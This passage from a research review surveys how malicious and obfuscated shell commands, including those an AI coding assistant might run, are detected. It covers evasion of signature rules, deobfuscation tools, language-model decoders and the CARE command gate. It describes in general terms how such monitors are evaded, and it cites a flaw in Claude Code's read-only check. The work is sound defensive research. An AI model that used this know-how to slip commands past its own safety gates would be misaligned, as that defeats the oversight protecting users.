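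Older methods remain in use alongside language models. *One Detector Fits All* (2025), which looks for malicious Python packages, uses regular expressions to count signs of base64 and split-up strings, then passes the counts to decision trees. A match is therefore one input to a learned model and does not by itself classify a package as malicious.

### Why scores fall outside the laboratory

Near-duplicates shared between training and test data can make a detector look better than it is. A detector trained on one command can easily classify another that differs only in its web address. Hendler and colleagues removed such copies in 2019, which shrank their labeled data by 41%, from 198,477 items to 116,976. They point out that this makes their result a conservative estimate, because a detector in use would often encounter code it had already learned. That advantage applies only to repeated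 attacks, not to new ones.

A detector may also learn to recognize which collection a script came from. In *Breaking Obfuscation* (2025), a study of malicious JavaScript, one dataset combined 150,000 harmless scripts from one collection with 1,357 malicious scripts from another. The researchers then split these at random into training and test sets. Any formatting difference between the collections would help the detector on both sets but not on scripts from elsewhere. *Detecting Fileless Cryptojacking in PowerShell Using AST-Enhanced CodeBERT Models* (2026) likewise merged 500 malicious scripts, which secretly mine cryptocurrency, with an older dataset of 1,770 malicious and 4,819 benign scripts.

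Researchers reuse old collections because labeled malware is scarce. *PowerDrive* (2019) tested its software on 4,079 malicious PowerShell scripts from 2017 that other studies had already used as a benchmark. A good score on such a collection may not carry over to newer attacks. Hendler and colleagues' best detector and a simpler one that counted pairs of words scored similarly at first, at 92.9% and 89.8%, but on data from later months they scored 89.4% and 64.3%.

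Malware research beyond scripts has similar problems. Bettaieb, D’hooge and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, examined eleven malware datasets and found scores above 99%, with simple models only 5.6 percentage points behind complex ones. A few dominant features biased the results, so a high score could come from an easy dataset instead of a good detector. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, add that public datasets often have incompatible features, which makes detectors harder to transfer between them.

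Even a test on later data may overstate how well a classifier works. *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25* (Gelman and Bergeron, August 2025) describes a command-line classifier that the security company Sophos trained on labels from rules, sandbox runs, customer investigations and customer data. Its AUC was 0.998 on commands from the three weeks after the training period, but only 0.614, not far above guessing, on commands that experts had labeled, mostly from real incidents.

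The experts' set was probably harder than everyday traffic, because Sophos built part of it with active learning, which often selects the examples that are hardest for a model to classify. But companies most need a checker for these hard cases, and the test on later data did not reveal the problem.

Sophos improved the classifier by adding unusual harmless commands to its training data. The original classifier had been trained mostly on common, simple harmless commands, and it had misclassified complicated ones as attacks. Sophos researchers searched customer data for rare commands, removed near-duplicates and used OpenAI's o3-mini to label the rest. Analysts checked a week of these labels and found that almost every command labeled harmless was harmless. Adding the harmless commands raised the AUC on the experts' set to 0.894, while the score on later data barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.999.

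## How do attackers get past signature rules?

A signature rule searches the text of a command as written, but the shell expands and decodes that text before acting on it. Many different texts can therefore have the same effect, so an attacker can often rewrite a command until no rule matches. Similarly, "4", "2 + 2" and "12 / 3" have the same value, but a search for "4" finds only the first.

### Where the text and the effect come apart

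After the shell expands a command line, it starts the program named there, which then interprets its own options. Programs often accept several spellings of the same option, or options in any order, so two commands can do the same thing even if they still look different after the shell expands them.

How much variation a detector has to handle depends on whether it reads a command before or after the shell processes it. *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 known ways to rewrite a Linux command and identifies which still appear in auditd, the Linux log of new processes. Eleven leave no trace there because the shell has already undone them. A self-check, output classifier or command gate reads the command before the shell does, so all 15 can still appear.

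As on a Mac, though, the log can omit part of the command. In one example from the same study, the log records only that a shell started and omits the part of the command that connected it to the attacker's machine.

Text filters in coding agents have had the same weakness as signature rules. Liu and colleagues cite CVE-2025-66032 as an example, a flaw in how Anthropic's Claude Code checked whether a command was read-only.

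### How many published rules can be evaded

The most thorough test of such rules used Sigma, an open format for rules that search computer logs. Volunteers maintain a large public collection of Sigma rules, which companies convert into queries for their own security software. *You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) examined all 292 rules in the February 2021 collection that covered new processes on Windows. This was the most common type of rule, and nearly half of its search terms applied to the command line.

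For each rule, the researchers first ran the malicious action on a Windows 10 machine and confirmed that the rule matched. They then looked for a command line that did the same thing without matching, and checked that it did not trigger another rule.

The researchers completely evaded 110 of the rules and partly evaded another 19, together 44% of the rules. A partly evaded rule has several alternative patterns, and they could get around at least one but not all of them. They suspected that 51 more rules could be evaded but could not confirm it, often because they did not have the malware the rule describes. Twelve rules were broken and did not detect what their writers intended.

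All the evasions fell into five broad types: inserting characters that the program ignores, substituting equivalent characters, leaving out optional ones, reordering the arguments, and writing a value in another notation. None of them needed Base64. The researchers describe these techniques as straightforward, and they produced at least three working variants for every rule they evaded.

The 44% is a share of rules, not of attacks. An intruder usually runs many commands, and evading the rule for one of them does not hide the rest. But the figure is a minimum, since it leaves out the 51 unconfirmed cases. The rules are also public, so attackers can test a command against them in private before using it, an advantage the study only partly captures. Some attackers will evade a rule by accident because they type the command differently from the person who wrote the rule.

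Uetz and colleagues don't think writing better rules would solve the problem. Rule writers usually start from one specific attack and cannot foresee every variation, and a rule that covered them all would be too complex or too slow to run.

### What it costs to keep up

Defenders usually write a rule after they have an example of the attack. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh et al., 2026) measured the delay for 45 software vulnerabilities, most of them in web applications. Only 37 received a rule in the three large public collections it checked. For 33 of those, attack code became public a median of 22 days before the first rule.

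It is hard to write a rule that also works on the next variant, even with examples at hand. In *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026), 60 participants, mostly students, wrote rules for malicious network traffic. They could test their rules on some samples but not on others, which the researchers kept hidden. The participants submitted 3,146 valid rules but had trouble making them work beyond the samples they could see. Experience made surprisingly little difference, although only three working experts took part.

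Rules also need upkeep. In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans (2026) traced the histories of 6,859 rules from Sigma and the security company Splunk. About 56% had their detection logic revised at least once. The median time to the first revision was 60 days for Sigma and 148 days for Splunk. One Sigma rule for encoded PowerShell commands had reached version 33, and its authors were still adding conditions.

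These revisions often don't settle on a final version. For a quarter to a third of the rules, maintainers alternated between catching more attacks and reducing false alarms. They often reduce false alarms by adding exclusions, which tell a rule to ignore certain matches. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that these exclusions accumulate and persist, so a rule can become narrower over the years even if nobody intends it to.

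Evading a signature rule probably takes less work than creating and maintaining one, though none of these studies timed an attacker and a defender on the same command. An attacker needs only one variant that works, while the defender has to wait for an example, write a rule, test it against ordinary activity and maintain it.

Automation could narrow the difference. Shoaib and colleagues built a program, Encore, that turns public attack code directly into rules, and those rules found attacks on 43 of the 45 vulnerabilities. But for 31 of the 43, the rules only identified requests to the vulnerable part of the software, which an analyst would still have to investigate. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) proposes using language models to write variants of an existing rule, chosen to suit the systems an organization runs.

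Uetz and colleagues warned that automatically generated variants could raise far too many false alarms, and language models do tend to write overly broad rules. *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) found that several general-purpose models produced correctly formatted rules with weak detection logic. A person therefore still has to review the drafts.

### Using rules to train a detector

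Uetz and colleagues' remedy, AMIDES, relies on the fact that a rewritten command usually still resembles the original. It learns from the signature rules, so nobody has to collect examples of attacks.

AMIDES first removes characters that attackers commonly insert and splits the command line into words. It discards long numbers and other strings that are probably unique, then gives rare words more weight than common ones. It does the same to the search terms in the rules. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, then learns a boundary between the rules' terms and ordinary commands from the organization's own network. A new command that falls on the rules' side of the boundary raises an alert, even if it matches no rule.

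The alert also lists the ten rules that the attacker most likely evaded. The correct rule was on that list for 95% of the evasions that AMIDES detected, and ranked first for 63%. The list gives an analyst an idea of what the command was for, which many learned detectors do not provide.

The researchers trained AMIDES on two weeks of events from a network with more than 50,000 users and tested it on the next two weeks. It detected 358 of their 512 evasions, or 70%, and raised no false alarms on about 74 million harmless events. A more sensitive setting caught 75%, but only about one alert in ten was correct. Even with a false-positive rate of about 0.005%, that setting raised roughly 3,500 false alarms in two weeks.

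AMIDES's perfect record on harmless events probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere. The events came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and related programs such as PDF viewers, and included only 266 different program names. A software developer's computer, where a coding assistant is most likely to work, runs a much wider range of commands. The researchers also wrote all the evasions themselves, by altering attacks that the rules already covered. They say AMIDES isn't meant to find completely new types of attack, and that an attacker might get past it by adding words common in harmless commands.

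### Training detectors on altered commands

Other researchers have tried to make learned detectors robust by adding altered attacks to the training data. Trizna and colleagues did this for reverse shells, commands that make a compromised machine connect to an attacker's computer and follow its instructions. Attackers can write a reverse shell in just as many ways as a download-and-execute command.

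The researchers turned known reverse shells into templates and filled in the variable parts, such as addresses and file names, to generate hundreds of thousands of variants. They kept 30% of the templates for testing. The harmless commands came from a company network of about 50,000 Linux machines.

At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, existing signature rules caught 3.37% of the test attacks. Gradient-boosted trees caught 7.12% when trained on only one version of each attack, and 99.94% when trained on the generated variants. A gain this large clearly shows that variety in the training data matters, but the exact figures are less certain. The same generator produced the training and test attacks, so real attacks may be harder to detect. The test set also had only about 235,000 harmless commands, so the false-positive rate depends on two or three false alarms.

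Even these detectors failed when the researchers altered the test attacks further. They assumed the attacker could not see the detector's scores, and used only changes that would still appear in the log. Adding text from ordinary commands hardly affected the decision trees, which stayed above 93% accuracy, but rewriting the attack itself reduced the accuracy of both the trees and a convolutional network to 0%.

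The researchers then used adversarial training, in which a model also learns from attacks altered to deceive it. This made the alterations ineffective against all four models they tested. Training against rewritten commands slightly reduced performance on unaltered ones, but training against both kinds of change together did not. The researchers caution that alterations missing from the training data might still work.

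The original decision trees relied mainly on signs of an attack, such as parts of a network address, but after adversarial training they relied mostly on words typical of the company's normal activity. A detector like that would probably need retraining before another organization could use it.

*One Detector Fits All* tested detectors of malicious Python packages against a stronger attacker, who can keep altering a package until the detector's score drops. The best model's detection rate fell from 95% to 24% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Adversarial training raised the detection rate to 87%, even though the researchers made new alterations specifically to evade the retrained model.

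The benefit was much smaller on real packages. Over 80 days, the original model found 242 of 354 malicious releases on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and the retrained one found 246. The retrained model did better on obfuscated packages and slightly worse on plain ones. The best version used a fifth of the altered packages in its adversarial training, and a version that used all of them found only 146 malicious releases.

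Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Windows commands. In *SENTINEL*, they tested BERT, an early language model, on commands altered in eight ways, including base64 encoding. BERT was 99% accurate on ordinary validation data, where about 94% of the commands were harmless, but 72% accurate on the altered commands. Training on altered examples raised its accuracy on them to 86%. The SENTINEL model, which also analyzes individual characters, reached 91%.

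SENTINEL's advantage is less certain at the low false-positive rates that companies need. At 0.1%, it detected 81.8% of the malicious validation commands and BERT detected 69.7%. That set had only about 65 malicious commands, so the difference is about eight commands.

### Why defenders keep rules

Despite these results, most organizations still rely mainly on rules, partly because rules are fast. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of command checkers, the simple rule-based ones took less than 3 milliseconds per command, while those that used language models took between 17 and 460. But the simple rule-based checkers were less accurate, and the best of them reached an F1 of about 73%.

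Rules are also easy to understand. *RulePilot* (2025) attributes their popularity to low overhead and explainable alerts. A matching rule has a name and a description of the attack, and an analyst who disagrees with it can change one condition without retraining a model.

Uetz and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 conference talk that rules tend to raise fewer false alarms than anomaly detection, which flags anything unusual. Trizna and colleagues' results fit this. Their two anomaly detectors caught none of the reverse shells at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, while the signature rules caught 3.37%.

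Many attackers don't adapt. Of the 254 malicious Python packages that the two models in *One Detector Fits All* found on PyPI, only 66 used any of the obfuscation techniques in the study. The true share of obfuscated packages may be higher, because they are more likely to escape detection. Two of the malicious skills uploaded to ClawHub in May 2026 followed the earlier template, so a rule for that template might have caught them even though the server was new.

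Rules can also miss attacks that weren't adapted to evade them, if nobody has written a rule that covers them. GuardDog, a rule-based scanner that *One Detector Fits All* used for comparison, caught less than 7% of the malicious packages before anyone altered them. To catch what rules miss, Uetz and colleagues run AMIDES, a learned detector, alongside the existing rules, so a command that matches a rule still raises an alert even if AMIDES doesn't flag it.

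## Can a checker decode a command before judging it?

Signature rules fail because an attacker can write the same command in many ways. A checker could instead undo the rewriting and then judge the result. A short program can decode a single layer of base64 almost instantly. But attackers often add other obfuscation that is harder to reverse, such as splitting a word into pieces that the script joins when it runs.

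The obfuscation hides attacks from existing scanners. For the 2019 paper *Effective and Light-Weight Deobfuscation and Semantic-Aware Attack Detection for PowerShell Scripts*, Li, Chen and colleagues obfuscated 75 malicious scripts in several ways and uploaded them to VirusTotal. On average, 13.2 antivirus engines flagged an original script, and at most 3.1 flagged an obfuscated version. Three engines also flagged harmless scripts once they were encoded, so the encoding, rather than the attack, triggered some of the remaining alerts.

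Decoders can rewrite the text by fixed rules, evaluate parts of the script, or record what the script does as it runs. A harmless line that joins "he" and "llo" and prints the result can show how these methods differ.

### Rewriting by fixed rules

The simplest decoder searches for known obfuscation patterns and replaces each one with its plain form. One rule might merge any two quoted strings joined by a plus sign, which turns "he" + "llo" into "hello". If the script first stores "he" in a variable, the rule no longer matches.

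*PowerDrive* removes obfuscation layer by layer. It first uses text patterns to classify the outer layer as split-up strings, encoding or compression. For split-up strings, it uses further patterns to put the pieces back in order.

For the other two kinds of layer, PowerDrive lets the script do the decoding. A malicious script usually recovers its hidden text and passes it to a PowerShell command that runs text as code. PowerShell lets users redefine its commands, so PowerDrive replaces that command with one that prints the text instead of running it. It then looks for another layer in the printed text and repeats the process until it finds none.

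PowerDrive's developers reported that it accurately analyzed more than 95% of the malicious scripts in their collection. It did much worse in a later comparison by other researchers, partly because it deleted line breaks, which left most of its output unusable as PowerShell.

### Evaluating pieces of the syntax tree

A decoder that parses the script can find obfuscated pieces by their grammar. If a script builds "hello" by adding two strings, the decoder finds that addition in the syntax tree, evaluates it and puts "hello" in its place. It doesn't need a separate rule for every trick, because an obfuscated script normally contains the code that recovers its own hidden text. But the decoder has to evaluate enough of that code to recover the whole string without running part of the attack.

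Li, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out the parts of a script's syntax tree that look obfuscated. Their tool evaluates the innermost parts first, because the outer ones depend on them. They tested it on 2,342 harmless and 4,141 malicious scripts. On average, obfuscated scripts were 0.5% similar to the originals before decoding and about 80% afterward. Decoding took less than half a second for an average script of 5.4 kilobytes.

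Once the scripts were decoded, Windows Defender detected 75.0% of the attacks, up from 0.3%, and VirusTotal detected 90.0%, up from 2.65%. Neither flagged any of the decoded harmless scripts. The scanners could therefore already recognize most of these attacks, but the obfuscation had prevented them from doing so.

This tool evaluates each piece separately, so it cannot resolve one that uses a variable set elsewhere in the script. Chai, Ying and colleagues, in *Invoke-Deobfuscation*, addressed this in 2022 by tracking variables. Their tool, also called Invoke-Deobfuscation, works as follows:

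1. It undoes surface changes such as random capital letters and abbreviated command names.
2. It goes through the syntax tree and records the value of each variable in a table when the script sets it.
3. When it reaches a piece it can evaluate, it looks up any variables, computes the result and writes it exactly where the piece was.
4. If the result is itself a script to be run, it starts again on that script.

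The tool would recover "hello" even if "he" were stored in a variable. On 39,713 malicious scripts, it lowered an obfuscation score by 46% on average, and the decoded scripts had the same network behavior as the originals. Its main weakness is variables that change inside a loop, because their values depend on how many times the loop has run.

Chai and colleagues also found that about 98.8% of 1,127,349 malicious PowerShell samples from early 2021 were obfuscated. This seems to conflict with Hendler and colleagues' observation that many malicious samples are not. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Chai and colleagues counted changes as small as extra spaces as obfuscation.

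### Observing the script as it runs

Encoded code must be decoded before it runs, and Microsoft's Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) lets antivirus software scan it at that point. PowerShell passes the text of each block of script to the antivirus program through AMSI before running it. If the script then decodes a base64 string and runs the result as code, PowerShell passes on the decoded text as a new block. A script with three such layers therefore produces several scans, and the last one covers the innermost code.

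AMSI gives the scanner the text of each block but not the values that the block computes. If a block joins two halves of a suspicious word and uses the result as data, the scanner receives only the halves. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *PowerPeeler* that malware has heavily exploited this weakness. AMSI is therefore much better at exposing a script encoded as a whole than words split up inside a script.

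PowerPeeler is a modified version of PowerShell that links each part of a script's syntax tree to the low-level instructions that carry it out. It saves the result of each instruction as the script runs, then replaces the obfuscated parts of the script with those results. If a piece inside a loop gives a different result each time, PowerPeeler leaves it unchanged.

The researchers collected 1,736,669 malicious samples and reduced them to 4,264 heavily obfuscated script files and 381 command lines. Their reported 95% success rate comes from a separate test. They obfuscated 100 scripts themselves, half of them harmless, and checked the decoded versions by hand. The table shows the results of that test and the number of network addresses, file paths and registry keys (Windows settings) that each tool revealed in the 381 real command lines.

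| Tool | Correct, out of 100 scripts | Items found in 381 command lines |
|---|---|---|
| No decoding | – | 26 |
| PowerDrive | 0 | 15 |
| Li, Chen and colleagues' tool | 15 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 17 | 308 |
| Invoke-Deobfuscation | 46 | 285 |
| PowerPeeler | 95 | 433 |

The 100 scripts were harder to decode than a command with one layer of base64 because the researchers had obfuscated each script two or three times. The real command lines are closer to what an AI assistant might write, and GPT-4 did much better on them. But the researchers counted any text in the form of an address or path, so an invented address would also have counted.

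PowerPeeler also preserved the behavior of the command lines better than GPT-4 did. Of PowerPeeler's 374 valid results, 99.7% made the same sequence of important system calls as the original, compared with 79.3% of GPT-4's 334.

PowerPeeler decodes a script by running it, so it reveals only the branches the script takes during that run. It cannot decode text if the key comes from outside the script. The researchers ran each sample in a fresh virtual machine, and doing that for every command an agent issues would be a lot of work. PowerPeeler processed the command lines at 137 bytes per second, so one of average length (1.8 kilobytes) would take about 13 seconds.

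These tools also work only with PowerShell. The Mac attacks used commands written for other shells, so a checker would need a different parser or modified versions of those shells to decode them the same way.

### Can language models decode by reading?

A language model can try to decode text in any shell or programming language without running it. But it generates the decoded text token by token, with no guarantee that every character is right.

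*Assessing LLMs in Malicious Code Deobfuscation of Real-world Malware Campaigns* (Patsakis, Casino and Lykousas, 2024) reports an early large test using 2,000 PowerShell scripts from Emotet, a criminal operation that spread malware through email attachments. The scripts downloaded and ran a program from one of several web addresses. Ordinary software had already removed the base64 encoding, so the models mainly had to reassemble split-up strings.

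GPT-4 recovered 69.56% of the addresses, Gemini Pro 36.84%, Code Llama 22.13% and Mixtral 11.59%. GPT-4's score rose to 88.78% when only the domain had to be right. But it also invented 1,013 domains, and Mixtral invented 9,415. Many were damaged versions of real domains. For example, two models shortened "blueyellowshop" to "blueyellows".

A checker that gets one letter of an address wrong can still recognize that hidden text downloads and runs a program. But if it looks up the wrong address in a database of malicious sites, it will probably find nothing and may let the command through. Patsakis and colleagues also worried that a rule based on an invented domain could block a legitimate site.

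Models can also change what a program does while making it easier to read. Chen, Jin and Lin (2025), in *JsDeObsBench*, asked six models to clean up obfuscated JavaScript programs, then ran the results to see whether they still worked. On average, about 37% failed, but for GPT-4o, the best model, only about 7% did. In one failure, the model misread two character codes and put three parts of the input in the wrong order.

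Results were far worse on malware. On average, about 15% of the cleaned-up versions behaved like the original, compared with about 85% for two conventional tools. This was partly because GPT-4o refused many of the requests.

Misleading names can also survive decoding. In some tests in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 copied false names from obfuscated code into its cleaned-up version.

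Base64 alone is a minor obstacle. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador, 2026) tested five models on 336 harmless JavaScript programs, each with an IP address hidden in it. Four of the models found every address that was encoded in base64, even though most of the five dated from 2024.

The same models found almost none of the addresses once the researchers encrypted them, even though the key and the decryption code were in the program. This result may understate what models can do. The prompt allowed only a yes, no or "don't know" and the address, so the models had no room to write out the calculation, and newer models are much stronger. When the models failed, they sometimes guessed, and one incorrect private network address appeared in 206 answers.

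*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 634 real malicious scripts. Two security experts identified by hand the web addresses, domains, IP addresses and file names in each script and how the script hid them. The table shows the share of these items that three of the models recovered without running the scripts.

| How the script hid the item | Items | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
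|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hidden | 858 | 91.7% | 89.4% | 66.9% |
| One step of joining or reordering | 230 | 90.9% | 88.3% | 27.8% |
| One step of decoding, such as base64 | 85 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| Two steps | 156 | 69.9% | 69.2% | 2.6% |
| Three or more steps | 21 | 19.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Logic specific to the script | 1,230 | 35.4% | 46.1% | 1.5% |

The two stronger models handled one step fairly well but made more errors as the number of steps increased. The row for three or more steps is based on only 21 items, and the two models differ there by a single item. Values that a script builds up in a loop were the hardest, as they had been for Invoke-Deobfuscation.

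These scripts were also much longer than a typical command. The PowerShell ones averaged about 25,000 tokens, and models generally recovered less from longer scripts. A one-line command with a single layer of base64 should be easier to decode, but Kim and colleagues did not test such commands separately.

About 31% of the items that GPT-5.6 Terra reported were wrong. The stronger models' errors were often close to a real item, such as an address with a few characters changed, so they are hard for an analyst to notice. Smaller models often copied example addresses from the prompt, which are easy to filter out.

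Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 refused to analyze the samples, so Kim and colleagues left them out of the results. A checker that refuses returns no verdict, so the developer has to decide in advance whether to block the command or let it run.

### Giving the model a decoding tool

A model can call an ordinary program to decode base64 exactly, then judge the output itself. *CHASE* (2026), a system of AI agents that examines malicious Python packages, has separate tools for base64 and for a common form of encryption. Its designers also kept long random-looking strings away from the model where they could. For example, one tool computes a downloaded file's fingerprint and looks it up in a database, so the model never has to copy the fingerprint.

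There is little direct evidence on how much such tools help. Kim and colleagues tested them only with Qwen3-8B, a small model. With tools for decoding and joining strings, the model found 73% of the items that were not hidden, up from 67%, and copied far fewer examples from the prompt. But it recovered fewer of the items hidden behind standard steps, partly because the extra tool calls sometimes led to unusable answers. Combining the tools with additional training raised the share of reported items that were correct from 31% to 48%.

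A stronger model would probably use the tools better. A developer can also decode the command first, as CARE does to a limited depth, and give the model both versions, so that decoding doesn't depend on the model calling a tool. For base64, this takes almost no computation and removes the risk of a corrupted address. The model's own ability to read code is then more useful for unusual obfuscation that the decoder does not cover.

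### The program at the other end

Perfectly decoding a download-and-execute command reveals only an address and an instruction to run whatever is there. The program is still on someone else's server. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested PowerPeeler on real samples, they disabled its download commands and excluded downloaded programs from the analysis. Any part of the script that depended on a download stayed unchanged.

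The address is sometimes enough to identify an attack, but attackers often use legitimate services. Kim and colleagues found that malicious PowerShell scripts frequently stored files on GitHub and Dropbox or used Telegram to deliver them. A checker cannot block these services without blocking a lot of ordinary work, and a domain's good reputation is weak evidence that a particular file is safe.

A checker can download the program and examine it. CHASE has a tool that does this for files up to a size limit, and PowerDrive also retrieves and stores the files that a script would download. But the first file may only lead to another, like the loader in Wardle's Claude example. Kim and colleagues collected malicious scripts written in VBScript, an older Windows language, and 42% of them had one address for the first download and another for a second stage.

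Checking one address may not be enough either. The Emotet scripts contained an average of 6.6 addresses each and tried them in turn until a download worked.

Even a thorough examination applies only to the file the checker received. Whoever controls the server can replace the program before the command runs, without changing the command's text. To prevent this, the software around the assistant can download the file once, scan that copy and run the same copy. It can also compute a cryptographic hash of the scanned file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and refuse to run any file with a different hash. Both methods require control over how the command runs, which a classifier that only reads the assistant's output does not have.

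### Downloads and execution in separate commands

An assistant can also download a file with one command and run it with another, perhaps many steps later. Developers routinely do this, for example when they download a project and then run its setup script. Even when perfectly decoded, the first command is an ordinary download and the second runs a local file.

A gate that judges each command in isolation, as CARE does, cannot connect a download to a later command that runs the downloaded file. A checker with access to the whole session could keep a list of downloaded files and apply the stricter download-and-execute rules whenever a command would run one of them. It would have to update the list when a command renames, copies or unpacks a listed file. It would also flag a lot of normal development work, so it would still need a way to distinguish a trusted project from a hostile one.

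### Why no detector can be perfect

In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly identify every computer virus, meaning a program that spreads by copying itself into others. The proof is a short argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists. Given any program, it always finishes and correctly reports whether that program would spread.
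2. Someone could then write a new program that contains the detector and runs it on the new program's own code.
3. The new program is written to do the opposite of the verdict. If the detector reports a virus, the program stops without spreading. If the detector reports no virus, it spreads.
4. Both verdicts are therefore wrong, so the perfect detector cannot exist.

Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable. The argument also applies to behaviors other than spreading, such as downloading malware, because the new program could download malware or not, depending on the detector's verdict.

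The proof rules out only a detector that always gives an answer, is always right and covers every possible program. A useful checker can relax any of these requirements by referring uncertain cases to the user, allowing a small number of errors, or handling only certain kinds of command. A gate could catch every download-and-execute command by blocking everything it could not prove harmless, but it would also block many harmless commands.

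Practical decoders already make compromises of this kind. No program can determine in every case whether another program's loop will end, which is a closely related problem. To finish its work, PowerPeeler treats a loop as endless if the recorded values are still the same after ten repetitions. The researchers also limited every tool to two minutes per script.

Decoding base64 doesn't have this difficulty, because it always finishes after one pass through the text. The commands in the ClawHub and shared-chat attacks had a visible decoding step or download, which a checker could recognize without contradicting Cohen's proof. The proof also doesn't give an error rate for real checkers, so researchers can find that only by testing them on real commands.

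## How well do separate classifiers judge commands that assistants write?

After decoding a command as far as it can, a checker has to decide whether to let it run. CARE, the gate that Liu and colleagues presented in July 2026, caught about three-quarters of the dangerous commands in its main test and flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. Most safety models designed for conversations did much worse on the same commands. But CARE was less accurate on commands from other collections, and very few commands in its main test downloaded and ran a program.

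### How CARE scores a command

CARE judges commands for Bash and similar Linux shells. It first rewrites each command in a standard form by removing extra layers of shell around it, tidying quotation marks, decoding base64 and undoing some simple obfuscation. This step applies fixed rules in a single pass and never runs any of the text. CARE also keeps the original wording, so later steps can search both versions.

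CARE then gives the command four scores, each from 0 to 1:

- The meaning score depends mostly on which program the command starts. CARE has a list of about 250 programs in nine classes. Programs that only read files score 0, programs that fetch things from the network score 0.40, programs that run other commands score 0.60, and destructive ones score 1. Suspicious options or targets raise the score.
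- The path score depends on which files the command touches. Reading an ordinary system configuration file scores 0.10 and writing to one scores 0.70. Touching a file of passwords or keys scores at least 0.85 either way.
- The pattern score comes from 139 signature rules. Of these, 92 come from MITRE ATT&CK and 31 from GTFOBins, a public catalog of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse. Liu and colleagues wrote the other 16, which count for less. Download-and-execute commands have 32 rules, more than any other kind of danger.
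- The structure score depends on how the parts of the command fit together. A pipe into a shell or another interpreter scores 1, while an ordinary pipe scores 0.05.

The total is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15, warns about one that scores at least 0.15 but less than 0.35, and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. The total score is not a probability. Liu and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds by trying them on 1,313 commands that they kept out of the test.

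One published example is a dangerous command that set a script to run whenever the shell closed. Because the command started a shell, its meaning score was 0.60. The other three scores were 0, so the total was 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18, which is in the warning range. CARE passed the command to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which classified it as dangerous, and CARE blocked it.

Another example is a developer's harmless command to copy files to a different machine. It scored 0.40 for meaning and 0.75 for matching a rule about such transfers, so the total was 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345, just below the threshold for blocking. The language model judged it safe and CARE let it run. This command scored nearly twice as high as the dangerous one, so no threshold could have allowed it and blocked the dangerous one, which is why CARE also uses a language model.

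CARE blocks most commands in the warning range without sending them to the model. It does this when a command matches a strong rule from a public catalog, writes to a protected file, accesses a secret one, or has a high meaning score in a high-risk class. In the main test, 117 of the 549 commands received a warning. CARE blocked 94 of them immediately and sent the other 23 to the model, which blocked 20 and released three harmless file transfers.

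Those releases reduced false positives from six to three, a change too small to rule out chance, and did not change the number of dangerous commands CARE caught. Almost all of CARE's performance in this test therefore came from fixed rules, which took an average of 0.34 milliseconds per command.

### The main test

The main test had 220 dangerous commands and 329 harmless ones. Of the dangerous commands, 137 came from Atomic Red Team, an open-source library that imitates attackers' techniques, and 71 from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky tasks for coding agents. Liu and colleagues picked the other 12 by hand. The harmless commands were 299 from NL2Bash, a collection of Bash commands with English descriptions, and 30 that developers commonly use. Commands made from the same template all went into either the tuning data or the test, so CARE could not score well just by recognizing near-copies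 of commands in the tuning data.

Liu and colleagues also ran several other checkers on these commands. Three were safety models designed mainly for text: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Another was their reconstruction of a four-layer guard that Shan, Xin and colleagues designed for the OpenClaw agent (*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, 2026).

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
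|---|---|---|
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% |
| CARE without the language model | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| Reconstructed four-layer guard | 57.27% | 0.30% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.55% | 1.22% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 30.00% | 1.82% |
| 22 signature rules | 17.27% | 0.00% |
| Granite Guardian | 82.27% | 45.90% |

CARE missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands and flagged three of the 329 harmless ones. Granite Guardian missed only 39 dangerous commands but flagged 151 harmless ones. A developer would probably turn off a classifier that blocked almost half of all harmless commands.

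CARE could catch far more dangerous commands if its users accepted more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a warning from 0.15 to 0.10, the version without a language model caught 96.82% of the dangerous commands and flagged 23.10% of the harmless ones. Both figures are better than Granite Guardian's. Of the 53 dangerous commands that CARE missed at the higher threshold, 46 had scored between 0.10 and 0.15, as had many harmless commands.

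The researchers also removed each score in turn. Detection fell to 42.27% without the meaning score, 52.73% without the path score, and 60.91% without the pattern score. Removing the structure score made little difference (73.18%), although that score responds most strongly to a pipe into a shell. It might matter more in a test with more download-and-execute commands.

### How many of the commands download and run something?

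The 12 hand-picked commands were included because public collections contain few examples of download-and-execute commands and of attacks that exhaust a computer's resources. Liu and colleagues sorted all 220 dangerous commands by type and found only five download-and-execute commands. CARE caught four of them, Granite Guardian caught all five, and the 22 signature rules and the four-layer guard each caught two.

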